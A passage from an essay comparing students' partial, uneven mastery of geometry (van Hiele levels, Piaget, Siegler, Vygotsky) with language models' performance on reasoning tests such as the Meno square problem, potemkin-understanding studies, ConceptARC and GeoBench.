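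Stols and colleagues found that questions meant for higher levels were generally harder, which broadly supported the order of the levels. But one question meant for the fifth level was only about average in difficulty, because it asked students to combine "if … then" statements and needed no knowledge of other geometries. A question about whether squares share all the properties of rectangles was harder than the others at the third level. Earlier researchers had also found that students often do worse on questions like this, about whether one class of shapes includes another, than on some questions at higher levels.

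One reason may be that the answer depends partly on convention. Euclid's word for a four-sided figure with right angles and unequal sides excluded squares, and a student who uses "rectangle" the same way makes no mistake in logic. But Shaughnessy and Burger describe students who did make one. They agreed that a rectangle fitted their own definition of a parallelogram, but denied that it was a parallelogram because it didn't look like one.

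A student may also be at different levels for different concepts. In 1983 Joanne Mayberry reported finding this in interviews with trainee teachers about seven topics, including squares, circles and parallel lines, although the levels still came in van Hiele's order. Gutiérrez and Jaime, in *Estudio de las características de los niveles de van Hiele*, compared trainee teachers' results on tests about polygons, measurement and solids. They also found that the first four levels formed an order, but had doubts about the fifth. A single van Hiele level is therefore a rough summary of what a person can do, much like an overall score for reasoning.

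### Students between levels

Interviews show more of how students think than multiple-choice questions do, because the interviewer can ask for reasons. Burger and Shaughnessy (1986), in *Characterizing the van Hiele Levels of Development in Geometry*, interviewed 45 students, from the first years of primary school to university. They asked the students to draw, name and sort shapes, to guess a hidden shape from clues, and to decide whether a four-sided figure whose opposite sides are equal must have parallel sides. Three researchers then studied 14 of the recorded interviews and gave each of those students a van Hiele level on each task.

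Bud, a fifth grader, told his triangles apart by which way they pointed. He first thought there were about 12 different triangles, then more than 1,000. To him, a square standing on one corner was not a square. Amy, an eighth grader, compared triangles by their angles and realised there was no limit to how many she could draw, but her definition of a rectangle excluded squares. Tom, a university mathematics student, proposed several statements about parallelograms and tried to prove them. Of the 14 students, he was the only one the researchers placed at the fourth level.

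Karen, a tenth grader, had taken a geometry course. She named all the shapes correctly and could explain that mathematicians prove theorems but assume postulates (axioms). "Theorems are important—but not for me," she said. When asked about the sides of the four-sided figure, she made careful drawings and reasoned from those. Under questioning, students like her sometimes reasoned briefly at the third level, then went back to the second when left to themselves.

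Burger and Shaughnessy concluded that the levels are more continuous than van Hiele's description suggests. Part of their evidence was that the three researchers sometimes disagreed about a student's level. This is weak evidence on its own, because people can disagree about which of two discrete levels a student is at if they can't see the student's reasoning clearly. The students who switched between levels on a single task are stronger evidence, but they may have been switching between two separate ways of reasoning. In that case, the ways of reasoning would be discrete, and only how often a student used each would be a matter of degree.

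Students' ability to write proofs also varies by degree. Sharon Senk, who had worked on the Chicago project, reported in 1985 that only about 30% of students in full-year courses that taught proof reached a standard of 75% on a test of writing proofs. Many of the others could manage easier proofs. In *Van Hiele Levels and Achievement in Writing Geometry Proofs* (1989), Senk followed 241 students through a year. Their proof writing in spring correlated at 0.5 with their van Hiele level the previous autumn and at 0.6 with their level that spring. The levels help to predict who will learn to write proofs, but they account for only about a quarter to a third of the variation in students' proof writing.

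### Degrees of acquisition

If students can be partly at one level and partly at another, a test should measure how far they have acquired each. In *An Alternative Paradigm to Evaluate the Acquisition of the van Hiele Levels*, Gutiérrez, Jaime and Fortuny (1991) designed such a test for solid geometry. They gave each student a score from 0 to 100 for each of the first four levels, and divided the scale at 15, 40, 60 and 85 into no, low, intermediate, high and complete acquisition. They acknowledged that these dividing points were somewhat subjective.

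The test had nine questions. In some, students handled cardboard solids and compared them with a cube. In another, they had to say whether three, four, five, six or seven equilateral triangles could meet to form a corner, as three rectangles do in the corner of a room, and prove their answer. A student might start by noticing that each angle is 60°, so six triangles around a point make 360° and lie flat.

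The researchers first decided which level an answer reflected, then marked how complete and accurate it was. A complete and correct answer got 100, clear reasoning that led to a wrong result got 75, an answer that mixed two levels got 50, and a correct answer with very little explanation got 25. An answer at one level counted as complete mastery of the levels below it and as zero for those above. A student's score for each level was the average over all the questions that could be answered at that level.

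Suppose a student is given four questions that can be answered at the third level. One of her answers mixes second- and third-level reasoning and earns 50 points for the third level. Another is a weak attempt at fourth-level reasoning, which earns 100 points for the third level and 20 for the fourth. The other two earn nothing. Her third-level score is the average, (50 + 100 + 0 + 0)/4 = 37.5, which is a low degree of acquisition. Her fourth-level score is 20/4 = 5.

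This way of marking separates reasoning from results, so students can earn credit for opposite answers if each gives a clear reason. In one question, students had to decide whether a solid's faces must be parallel in pairs if a central point cuts every line through it in half. One student said no, because a sphere has such a point but no parallel faces, and got full marks at the third level. Another said yes and gave an almost complete proof, which earned 80 at the fourth level.

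The researchers tested 41 trainee teachers and nine eighth-graders. If students acquired the third level all at once, nearly all of them should have scored close to 0 or 100 on it. But 20 students had not acquired it, three had acquired it completely, and the other 27 were in between. Because the scores are averages, a student in the middle may have reasoned fully at the third level on some questions and not at all on others, rather than partly on every question.

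For 46 of the 50 students, scores fell from each level to the next, as van Hiele's theory predicts. The marking rule produces much of this pattern, so it supports the theory less than it seems to. The third- and fourth-level scores came from the same four questions, and any answer at the fourth level earned full marks at the third, so no student could score higher at the fourth. The first two levels also shared most of their questions. The order could easily fail only between the second and third levels, which shared just one question, and all four exceptions were students who scored too low at the second level to fit the pattern. Gutiérrez and colleagues suggest that the test, the marking or the way these students had learned geometry might explain these exceptions.

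### One principle at several ages

Jean Piaget, a Swiss psychologist, proposed that children's thinking develops in four stages. Infants understand the world through their senses and movements. From about two, children use words and images but are easily misled by appearances. From about seven, they can reason logically about things they can see and handle, and from about eleven, they can reason about abstract possibilities.

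Piaget's best-known tasks are about conservation, the principle that a quantity stays the same if nobody adds anything or takes anything away. In the number task, an adult lays out two equal rows of counters and then spreads one of them out. Many four-year-olds say the longer row now has more. In other tasks, the adult rolls one of two equal balls of clay into a sausage. The adult then asks whether the two pieces still contain the same amount of clay, whether they weigh the same, or whether they would raise the water in a glass by the same amount.

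A child could answer all these questions by arguing that nobody has added or removed any clay and that one could roll the sausage back into a ball. But in Piaget's experiments, children typically used this kind of argument for number at about six or seven, for the amount of clay at seven or eight, for weight at nine or ten, and for volume only at eleven or twelve. Piaget called this spread *décalage* (French for "gap" or "time lag"). It fits poorly with a theory of general stages, because a nine-year-old may reason at the new stage about the amount of clay and at the old one about its weight.

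Piaget could reply that the tasks require more than the shared principle. To answer the question about water, for example, a child must know that how far the water rises depends on the clay's size, not its weight. That may explain why volume comes last, but it means that having the principle is not enough to reason well about every quantity.

Children's answers also depend on how an adult asks the question. In 1974 James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson had a "naughty teddy" disturb the counters, as if by accident, and many more young children said the number hadn't changed. When an adult deliberately moves the counters and repeats the question, a child may suppose that the adult expects a different answer. The age at which a child is judged to have conservation therefore depends on both the quantity and the test.

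### Old methods alongside new ones

The American psychologist Robert Siegler compared development to overlapping waves, rather than a staircase with a child on one step at each age. At any time, a child has several strategies for the same kind of problem. With age and practice, the child uses better strategies more often, but may keep using an old one for years after discovering a better one.

A child adding 3 and 5 may remember the answer, count from one to eight, or start at five and count up three. She may use one of these methods today and another on the same sum tomorrow. In a 1987 study, Siegler found that averaging young children's answering times hid this variation. The averages fitted the theory that children always counted up from the larger number, but when he asked them after each sum how they had done it, they reported using that method only about a third of the time.

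This is close to what Burger and Shaughnessy saw in Karen, who knew about deduction but preferred to draw. It is harder to reconcile with the classroom version of van Hiele's theory. The Ohio Department of Education's *Van Hiele Model of Geometric Thinking*, a guide for teachers, describes the ideal outcome as one in which "the new level of thought replaces the old". Yet even mathematicians keep the old way of thinking. They draw figures to find out what to prove, but they have learned not to accept a figure as a proof.

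Siegler's evidence still allows for some sharp changes. A child must count up from the larger number for the first time on a particular day. But that first use is a poor guide to how she will add the following week, because she may go back to counting from one.

### What a learner can do with help

Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist of the 1920s and 1930s, thought that testing children only on what they can do alone misses an important difference between them. He described two children who both solve problems at the level of an average eight-year-old. When an adult helps with a first step or a leading question, one can solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds and the other only those meant for nine-year-olds. Vygotsky used the term "zone of proximal development" for the range between what a learner can do alone and what she can do with guidance.

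Several of the students in the American interviews were in this zone for proof. Don, a tenth-grader, wanted to give a deductive argument about parallelograms but needed persistent questioning from the interviewer to produce one, while Tom needed much less questioning.

It is hard to say how much help a learner has had. Meno's boy correctly solved a problem he had twice got wrong, but Socrates supplied the decisive line and so did part of the reasoning. The boy's solution would have been better evidence of his ability if Socrates had only asked him how to cut a square in half. Vygotsky also wanted to know what children would soon be able to do alone, so one can check his measure by later giving the learner a similar problem without help.

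### What is partial and what comes in stages

People's ability to reason in geometry depends on the setting, as the market children's arithmetic did. A student may use definitions to reason about squares but rely on appearances for solids, or prove a statement only after a hint. Her reasoning is therefore partial in a stronger sense than that she sometimes makes mistakes.

The order of the first four levels is more stage-like. It has held up in several tests, though the evidence for it is weaker than the figure of 46 students in 50 suggests. Much of the order may come from geometry itself rather than from how minds develop. A student has to know some properties of a rectangle before working out which ones are enough to make a shape a rectangle, and needs a definition before writing a proof about rectangles. This would also explain why the order depends so little on age. Where a harder topic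 doesn't build on an easier one, the order often fails, as it did with the "if … then" question that Usiskin's team had placed at the fifth level.

Testing examples and proving a statement are also different kinds of method. When asked whether a figure with parallel opposite sides must also have equal opposite sides, one student told Shaughnessy and Burger that you would have to try many cases, and even then couldn't be completely sure. The student had seen that drawing more figures cannot prove the statement. Someone who learns to prove it has gained a new kind of method, even if she uses it only occasionally.

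It may therefore be easier to assign a level to an answer than to a person. Fenigstein, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Inferring Teachers' Geometric Content Knowledge*, asked 31 trainee teachers for written answers to geometry problems. One question was whether a shape with four equal sides must be a rhombus. The answer "No, maybe it is a square" shows reasoning at the second level, while someone at the third would know that a square is a kind of rhombus. Two experts independently assigned levels to 226 answers and agreed closely, with a score of 0.84 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But some answers mix levels. One student tested by Gutiérrez and colleagues noted that a slanted solid and a cube both had parallel faces and equal edges, then said the only difference was that they didn't have the same shape.

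## Whether a language model can be judged like a student

A student like Karen, who knows what a proof is but would rather measure a drawing, reasons in geometry to some degree. Language models also solve some problems and fail at others that look much the same, so it is natural to judge them as a teacher judges a student. As an argument, this has two premises:

1. A student with partial, uneven mastery of a subject reasons in it to some degree.
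2. Language models show the same pattern of partial, uneven mastery.

It probably follows that language models reason to some degree too.

The interviews with geometry students support the first premise. The second is less secure, because a mixed record of successes and failures is not enough to show partial understanding. An answer key with half its pages missing also answers some questions correctly and others not at all, but it doesn't reason. Teachers credit a student with partial understanding because they know more about her than her marks. Her mistakes are ones that people make on the way to understanding, she can do easier problems of the same kind, and she can use a hint again the following week. The argument by analogy is only as strong as the language model's resemblance to the student in these respects.

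### Preschoolers, D students and babblers

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner measured AI progress in school ages. He compared GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-school student. He expected the trend to continue, and according to *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* he found it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. In September 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao compared OpenAI's o1 to a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student" (quoted in Willison, 2024). With plenty of hints, o1 could reach a correct and well-written solution, but it didn't come up with the main ideas itself.

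Age is a useful summary of what a child can do because children's abilities tend to develop together. A teacher who hears that a new pupil works at the level of a good 16-year-old can expect him to add fractions, arrange to meet two friends and remember yesterday's lesson. A user of GPT-4 could not safely assume all of this about the model. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that GPT-4 was uneven, ahead of high-school students at some tasks and behind them at others, but he attributed most of its weaknesses to obstacles that developers could remove. By the autumn of 2026, models were proving theorems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, and their ability in mathematics did not correspond to any school year.

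A commenter on eggsyntax's post used students to make the opposite case, arguing that language models learn like a struggling D student. Such a student either doesn't try to build a mental model of the subject or can't follow the teacher, so she matches patterns instead. With enough examples she can predict well, but she needs far more of them than an A student and finds it harder to explain what she knows. According to the commenter, models sometimes perform like A students only because they have advantages no D student has, such as unlimited attention and an enormous amount of training data. As evidence, the commenter pointed out that a model may quote a correct textbook definition and then fail to apply it.

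eggsyntax replied that implicit knowledge is often all anyone needs. Nearly all native speakers produce and understand sentences without an explicit model of grammar, and linguists, who do have one, are not much better at everyday conversation. eggsyntax conceded that an explicit model helps a great deal with arguments in which every step needs a justification. The comparison with a D student also concedes more than a sceptic might like. The commenter allows that her implicit knowledge eventually predicts as well as a proper model of the subject, and that experience can make her competent. A D student reasons poorly, but she does reason.

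In *Better Babblers*, the economist Robin Hanson draws on 18 years of marking student essays as a professor. He tries to teach a structure of concepts, but thinks the median student mostly learns which words to use and which of them tend to go together. When the right answer to an exam question differs from the one those associations suggest, most students get it wrong. Hanson calls talk that relies on such associations "babbling", and predicted that machines would get better at it and imitate weak student essays.

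If Hanson is right, some students have partly mastered essay-writing without doing much of the reasoning an essay is supposed to show, which weakens the first premise. But his observation is a teacher's impression, without figures, and it concerns how students handle unfamiliar theory in an exam. The same students presumably reason well enough about everyday matters. His observation is more useful as advice to examiners that a question tests understanding only if someone who merely knew which words go together would get it wrong.

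### ChatGPT and Plato's square

In 2025 the mathematics education researchers Nadav Marco and Andreas Stylianides published a study in which they asked ChatGPT-4 to double the area of a square, the problem Socrates gives the boy in Plato's Meno. They wanted to know whether the program would retrieve Plato's solution or develop its own. According to the University of Cambridge, where Stylianides works, they first imitated Socrates' questions, then deliberately introduced errors, queries and new versions of the problem.

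The researchers expected ChatGPT to recite Plato's solution, but it used algebra and multiplied the side by √2. They tried to lead it into the boy's mistake of doubling the side, but failed. When they complained that its answer was only an approximation, it kept using algebra. It produced the square on the diagonal only after they told it they were disappointed that it couldn't give an "elegant and exact" answer. Yet it showed full knowledge of Plato's dialogue when they asked about it.

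Next the researchers asked ChatGPT to double the area of a 2 by 3 rectangle without changing its proportions, and it again multiplied both sides by √2. As the mathematician Tony Phillips recounts in the American Mathematical Society's *Tony’s Take October 2025* (2025), they then asked whether the solution with the diagonal could help here too. ChatGPT correctly answered that the rectangle's diagonal doesn't work, but wrongly said that no geometrical solution was available. One solution is to draw a square on each of two adjacent sides and use the diagonals of these squares, which are 2√2 and 3√2 long, as the sides of a new rectangle. Its area is 12, twice the original 6. The researchers taught ChatGPT this construction, and with some prompting it later used it to double the area of an equilateral triangle.

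Marco called this behaviour "learner-like", because ChatGPT seemed to try out ideas based on what had gone before. He thought there was almost no chance that the false claim about rectangles came from its training data. Phillips compares the mistake to a child's "bringed", which applies a rule to a verb that doesn't follow it. But he also suggests a less flattering explanation, which is that the training data contained no geometrical method for rectangles that ChatGPT could recall.

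ChatGPT's choice of algebra is weaker evidence of improvisation than Stylianides suggested. Stylianides argued that a program that was only remembering would almost certainly have given the classical solution straight away. But textbooks that scale lengths by √2 are probably far more common than discussions of the *Meno*, so one might expect a program that was remembering to use algebra. The algebraic answer was also a good one. √2 is an exact number, even though its decimal expansion never ends, and a student who defended it against her teachers' complaints would deserve credit. The triangle is better evidence of learning, because ChatGPT applied a method that the researchers had just taught it for a different shape.

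Marco and Stylianides stressed that language models don't think as people do, and that their study examined only the program's replies, not its workings. They proposed, as a metaphor, that a chatbot has a zone of proximal development, made up of problems it can solve with prompting but not immediately. Their evidence is one exchange with a model from 2023. It doesn't show how often even that model would have behaved this way, and it is a poor guide to current models.

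### The order of difficulty

If models resemble students in more than having mixed results, they should find roughly the same problems hard. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Vatter notes in *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs* that each solved the five easier problems and failed at the very hard sixth. They tied for 27th place with 46 students who had the same pattern of results.

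But Vatter, a mathematics professor, usually finds that models have different strengths and weaknesses from his students. He asks first-year students to prove that any *n* + 1 different whole numbers chosen from 1 to 2*n* + 1 include two with no common divisor greater than 1. With *n* = 2, for example, any three of the numbers from 1 to 5 include such a pair.

In dozens of attempts, ChatGPT-5-Instant, a 2025 model that answers without a long chain of thought, always stated that two neighbouring numbers never share a divisor, but it never finished the proof. It usually sorted the numbers into pairs, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on, with 2*n* + 1 left over. If two of the chosen numbers come from the same pair, the proof is complete. But the *n* pairs and the leftover number make *n* + 1 groups, so the chosen numbers might include exactly one from each. In that case, they include 2*n* + 1 and either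 1 or 2, which share no divisor. The model's answers either omitted this case or dismissed it with the false claim that an odd number never shares a divisor with an even one (9 and 6 are both divisible by 3).

The same model gave a sound outline of a proof that half of all prime numbers have the form *x*² + 3*y*². Understanding that proof takes years of coursework. Vatter can't imagine a student learning enough to do this and still making the mistake about odd and even numbers. He argues that people reach advanced mathematics only by absorbing basic logic so thoroughly that such mistakes feel wrong.

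Some of this regularity may come from the way universities teach. Students take courses in order and leave if they fail the early ones, so a professor rarely meets anyone who has studied advanced number theory without learning to write a simple proof. Where no school enforces the order, people also have gaps in basic skills, as the Indian market children did with sums on paper. Vatter also describes a phase in which students imitate the vocabulary and structure of proofs without keeping track of what each sentence does. ChatGPT's attempts sound much like this, but students usually go through the phase before they reach the advanced courses.

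The version of GPT-5 that reasons at length did solve the first-year problem. It appeared to write one of the same flawed proofs, find the flaw, fail to repair it and start again with a different approach, which worked after a couple of minutes. Vatter finds this alien, because a person would have sensed how close the first attempt was. But a teacher would be pleased with a student who checked her work and started again.

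In a larger study, *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (2024), Zhou and colleagues had people rate how hard they found questions of several kinds, including additions and anagrams, and then tested several families of models on them. The models made more mistakes on the questions that people found harder, but they also made mistakes on easy ones, and there was no level of difficulty below which a user could trust them. The newest models in the study were versions of GPT-4, so the error rates are out of date.

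The order of difficulty matters to an examiner because it lets her use a student's answers to a few questions to predict the answers to many others. Suppose Ann and Ben each answer six of ten questions correctly. Ann gets the six easiest right, while Ben's six range from easy to hard. The examiner can make a good guess at whether Ann will solve an eleventh question from its difficulty, but the difficulty doesn't help her predict whether Ben will. Item response theory, which puts solvers and questions on one scale, works much better for people like Ann.

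The order also depends on how the examiner presents the problems. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, a post from 2025, describes several tasks that models failed, many of which an elementary school child would manage. One task was to slide six pieces to new places on a board of nine squares. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a solution in which pieces vanished and reappeared, and four other models each moved a piece diagonally, which the rules forbid. When the writer first asked how to solve such puzzles in general, Claude described a suitable algorithm, then wrote and ran a program that found a solution in 15 moves, the fewest possible because the distances from the pieces to their targets add up to 15 squares.

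One reader tried the same puzzle using only typed text, without drawing or copying anything, and kept losing track of the pieces before finding a 15-move solution. Another commenter pointed out that even this reader had an advantage, because a person sees three lines of text as a grid, while a model receives them as one long string. The puzzle is much easier for a child with a board in front of her than for anyone without one, so how hard it is for children relative to other puzzles is a poor guide to how hard it should be for a program that receives only text.

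### Correct definitions, incorrect uses

A teacher who hears a pupil correctly define a haiku as a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables will usually assume that the pupil can also recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why this assumption works for people but may not for models. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and they do so consistently. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will define a haiku that way and write one that way too.

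"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" represents an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that gives 1 to every statement or example valid under it and 0 to every other. The correct interpretation is *f*\*. A set of questions is a keystone if *f*\* is the only interpretation a person might have that agrees with *f*\* on all of them, and if no smaller set would be enough. A person who answers every question in a keystone correctly must therefore understand the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers them all correctly but its interpretation differs from *f*\* elsewhere. The name refers to Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

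A test designed for people is valid for models if models interpret concepts only in ways that people might. Otherwise, a correct answer can be weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. Suppose that 60 of 100 pupils understand a concept and can define it, and that two others have memorized the definition. Of the 62 pupils who define it correctly, 97% understand it. Now suppose that 60 of 100 models understand the concept, but 95 can define it, including those 60. Only 63% of those 95 models understand it.

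Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time to produce an example of it, and failed equally often to edit one. They were wrong a little over a quarter of the time about whether an example fitted the concept. The reported failure rate for this task was 0.55, on a scale where 1 is equivalent to guessing, which gets half of such questions wrong. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme.

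A pupil with a mistaken idea of a haiku would apply it consistently. To test whether models do the same, the researchers had them produce examples and then judge those examples in a separate query. GPT-4o's judgements contradicted its examples about 32% of the time, compared with only about 2% for DeepSeek-R1. R1 still misused concepts about as often as the other models, so its mistakes may have been more like a student's settled misconceptions.

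The study's weakness is that the researchers didn't give the same tasks to people. Instead, they relied on examples of mistakes they thought nobody who understood the concept would make. In another test, models wrote new questions, answered them and marked the answers. Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected its own answer. Many people who know what a second cousin is would make a similar mistake.

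A correct definition isn't always a keystone for people either. The geometry students who denied that a rectangle was a parallelogram could define a parallelogram but not apply the definition. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a keystone may need more than a definition. When they also required several correct uses, the models did only modestly better on further examples. The high failure rates are therefore good evidence that these models' definitions were a poor guide to what the models could do. Only a test of both models and students could establish how much worse a guide they are than students' definitions.

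### Missing early skills and shortcut rules

Infants learn that an object still exists when it is out of sight years before they learn any arithmetic. Li and colleagues, in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2025), tested more than 200 models that accept images on abilities of this kind and on more advanced ones that people acquire later. The models did worse on the early abilities than on the later ones, and larger models outperformed smaller ones by less on the early abilities, or not at all. One can usually infer a person's early skills from their later ones, but that inference would have been a mistake with these models.

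Writers rarely mention that a cup is still there after someone covers it with a cloth, which may be one reason models learn such facts less well than they learn algebra. But the test used images, which models of that period often misread, so the models may have failed some questions because they couldn't make out the picture.

A model can also reach the right answer using a rule the examiner did not intend. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for such rules using ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles similar to Chollet's but simpler. Each puzzle tests a basic idea such as "above and below" or "inside and outside". The researchers asked three reasoning models from 2025 to state their rule and produce the final grid, then judged whether the stated rule used the intended idea. They compared the results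 with people's answers from an earlier study.

o3 solved about 76% of the puzzles when it received them as text and could run code, slightly more than the 73% that people solved. But about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or relied on an unintended pattern, compared with about 7% of people's. In one puzzle, the solver had to give the colour in the middle of a line of cells. Claude Sonnet 4 instead took the colours that appeared least often and chose the one with the second-smallest code number. This rule fitted all the examples and happened to give the right answer.

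The comparison is not entirely fair, because people saw coloured pictures, in which no colour is smaller than another, while the models saw each colour as a number. Nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts if they had the numbers. For about 19% of their correct answers, people gave no rule or one that the researchers couldn't classify. People therefore solved between 54% and 68% of the puzzles in the intended way, depending on how many of those answers relied on the intended ideas. o3 solved at most 55% that way, so people probably did better, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

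When the puzzles were shown as pictures, o3 produced the right grid for only 29% of them but stated the intended rule for 40%, so its grid score understated how often it found the rule. A teacher marking a student's paper would give some credit for a correct rule even if the grid was wrong.

### Training data, memory and later learning

Students and models also acquire their abilities in different ways. *large language models are general but not that general*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that a typical person has seen far less text than a leading model but can generalise to a much wider range of tasks. For example, developers may have to build many simulated environments for a model to practise in before it can use a web browser. The essay suggests that people may do better because they keep learning from feedback or have better ways of representing information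 other than text.

The amount of practice someone needed doesn't change what she can do now, but it does affect how we should interpret a test result. A pianist who took twice as many lessons as her friend may play just as well. But a pupil who solves a new type of problem after doing 50 others has probably worked something out. We can be less sure of this with a model trained on millions of problems, because they may have included that type without the examiner knowing.

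The post about surprising failures takes this thought further. Developers could easily train a model on the failed tasks, so its writer would not count later success on them as any evidence of general ability. That would be reasonable if the later test used only the published tasks, but success on new tasks that required the same skills in unfamiliar forms would be evidence of more than training on those tasks. The writer was at first about 70% confident that reasoning models would not change the overall picture, but lowered this to 30% at most after discussing it with readers.

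A student can usually learn from her mistakes during a lesson and remember what she learned afterwards. The same post quotes someone who repeatedly beat o1 at tic-tac-toe with the same strategy in one conversation, while encouraging it to try something different. Commenters attributed failures like this partly to a model's internal numbers not changing after training ends. The model can use what it learns in a conversation only while the text of that conversation is in its input. Developers have since added memory systems that save information from earlier conversations and supply it later, but this is more like giving a student her old notes than giving her practice.

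This makes it harder to apply the zone of proximal development to a chatbot, because Vygotsky meant the zone to show what a child would soon be able to do alone. ChatGPT used the construction for rectangles on a triangle later in the same conversation, but in a new conversation without saved notes, it would have needed the same lesson again. Prompting is useful for showing what a model can do with help, but it doesn't predict what the model will be able to do alone next month.

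### Competence by a different route

These differences weaken the argument by analogy, but they don't show that language models can't reason. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against two assumptions that lead to that conclusion too quickly. The first, "auxiliary oversight", is that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested, when a feature of the test may have caused the failure. The second, "mechanistic chauvinism", is that a model that passes lacks real competence if it uses a different method from people.

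Tests of grammar illustrate auxiliary oversight. A researcher can ask a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gives better results, because a model may be sensitive to grammar without being good at answering questions about it. In another case, people did better than models on sentences with nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When a later researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

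Millière and Rathkopf illustrate mechanistic chauvinism by imagining a model that has learned a general method of addition different from the human one. The model can add because its method works for new sums, whereas a model that only looks up stored sums can't. The small network that added on a clock by combining rotations is a real example of such a method.

ChatGPT's persistent use of algebra in the *Meno* experiment also looks better from this point of view, because the algebraic method is more general than Plato's. Multiplying every length by √2 doubles the area of any flat shape, while building on the diagonal works only for squares.

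In ConceptARC, an unintended rule that depends on the order of the colour codes can fail if someone renumbers the colours, while a rule about the middle cell still works. One can therefore object to the colour-code rule without assuming that every good method must be human. Beger and colleagues agree that methods unlike people's are sometimes desirable, for instance in finding new patterns in protein sequences. They object to treating a high score as proof that a model has grasped the abstractions the puzzles were meant to test.

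One might object that we can only judge language models by human standards, because people are the only undisputed example of reasoning in language and models learn from text that people wrote. Millière and Rathkopf accept that researchers have to start by looking for abilities like our own, but they treat human abilities as a guide to what to look for, not as a list of conditions that a model must meet. If being made of neurons were part of the definition of reasoning, no experiment could find reasoning in a computer.

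Their position also limits what defenders of the models can conclude from a resemblance to students. If a system can reason without resembling a student, it can presumably also resemble one in many ways without reasoning. Defenders also can't blame every failure on auxiliary factors without removing those factors and showing that the model then succeeds. In either case, the important evidence is how widely the model's method works, which a comparison with a high-school student doesn't show. The comparison also encourages people to assume that the model has all of such a student's other abilities.

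## Ways of measuring degrees of reasoning

Most methods for measuring how well a model reasons come from educational testing. Teachers and psychologists designed them for people, so each method assumes something about learners, for example that they master easy things before hard ones. A method can work for language models if its assumption also holds for them, which researchers can often check.

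### Tests by level

A test organized by level assumes that harder skills build on simpler ones. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2025) borrowed this idea from the van Hiele levels for *GeoBench*, a set of 1,021 multiple-choice questions about geometry problems. A program generated the problems and checked every step of their solutions, so the models can't have seen them in a textbook.

The questions cover six tasks at four levels. At the first level, the model reads a measurement or a relationship from a diagram. At the second, it picks out a premise the solution doesn't need, or decides what must be established just before the conclusion. At the third, it identifies a theorem the solution doesn't use. At the fourth, it finds the step where a failed solution first went wrong. Every question has four options, so guessing gets about 25% right. Five people with doctorates also each answered a fifth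 of the questions.

| Level and task | GPT-4o | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reading measurements | 67% | 81% | 100% |
| 1. Reading relationships | 23% | 75% | 100% |
| 2. Spotting the unneeded premise | 44% | 70% | 78% |
| 2. Finding sub-goals | 58% | 91% | 100% |
| 3. Spotting the unused theorem | 35% | 54% | 57% |
| 4. Finding the faulty step | 24% | 22% | 53% |

People's scores mostly fell from one level to the next. But o3 was better at finding sub-goals than at reading diagrams, which would be odd in a pupil, who would have to read the diagram before planning a solution. The models could skip reading the diagram because the questions also described the problem in words. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 77% of the sub-goal questions right with the diagram and 75% without it.

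No model did clearly better than chance at finding the faulty step, though o3 solved 53% of a set of full problems from the same source. The design of the question may partly explain this. Feng and colleagues took the failed solutions from the same network of verified deductions as the correct ones, so the "faulty" step may be a valid inference that merely leads away from the goal. A model looking for an invalid step would not find one. The theorem question has a similar weakness, because someone who solves the problem differently may use different theorems.

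GeoBench's levels are stages in solving a problem, whereas van Hiele's are ways of thinking about shapes. A high score at GeoBench's second level therefore doesn't show whether a model would accept that a square is a rectangle. The averages also can't show whether one level builds on another. To find out, a tester would have to check whether a model that succeeds at a later stage of a problem has also succeeded at its earlier stages.

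Researchers can also create levels by adding steps. *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Geometric Structures?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) introduced GeomRel, a test in which each question describes a figure in words and asks how two parts of it are related. Many of the advanced questions combine two or three facts of the kind that the basic questions use one at a time. For example, if lines AB and CD in a plane are both perpendicular to EF, they must be parallel. If CD is instead perpendicular to a different line, GH, the right answer is that one can't tell.

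GPT-4o's average fell from 77.9% on the basic questions to 47.9% on the advanced ones. The average of five graduate students also fell, from 71.7% to 47.8%, though Wang and colleagues saw GPT-4o's drop as a limitation of the models. The averages on the advanced questions were nearly equal, but GPT-4o did better on lines (53% to the students' 39%) and the students did better on shapes (69% to GPT-4o's 58%).

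### Item response theory

Item response theory estimates the difficulty of each question from solvers' answers, and puts questions and solvers on the same scale. In its simplest version, the chance that a solver answers a question correctly is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

where exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. A solver whose ability equals the difficulty of the question has an even chance. Each additional point of ability multiplies the odds of success by 2.718. Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so the zero point is arbitrary, and a solver with an ability of 2 is not twice as able as one with an ability of 1.

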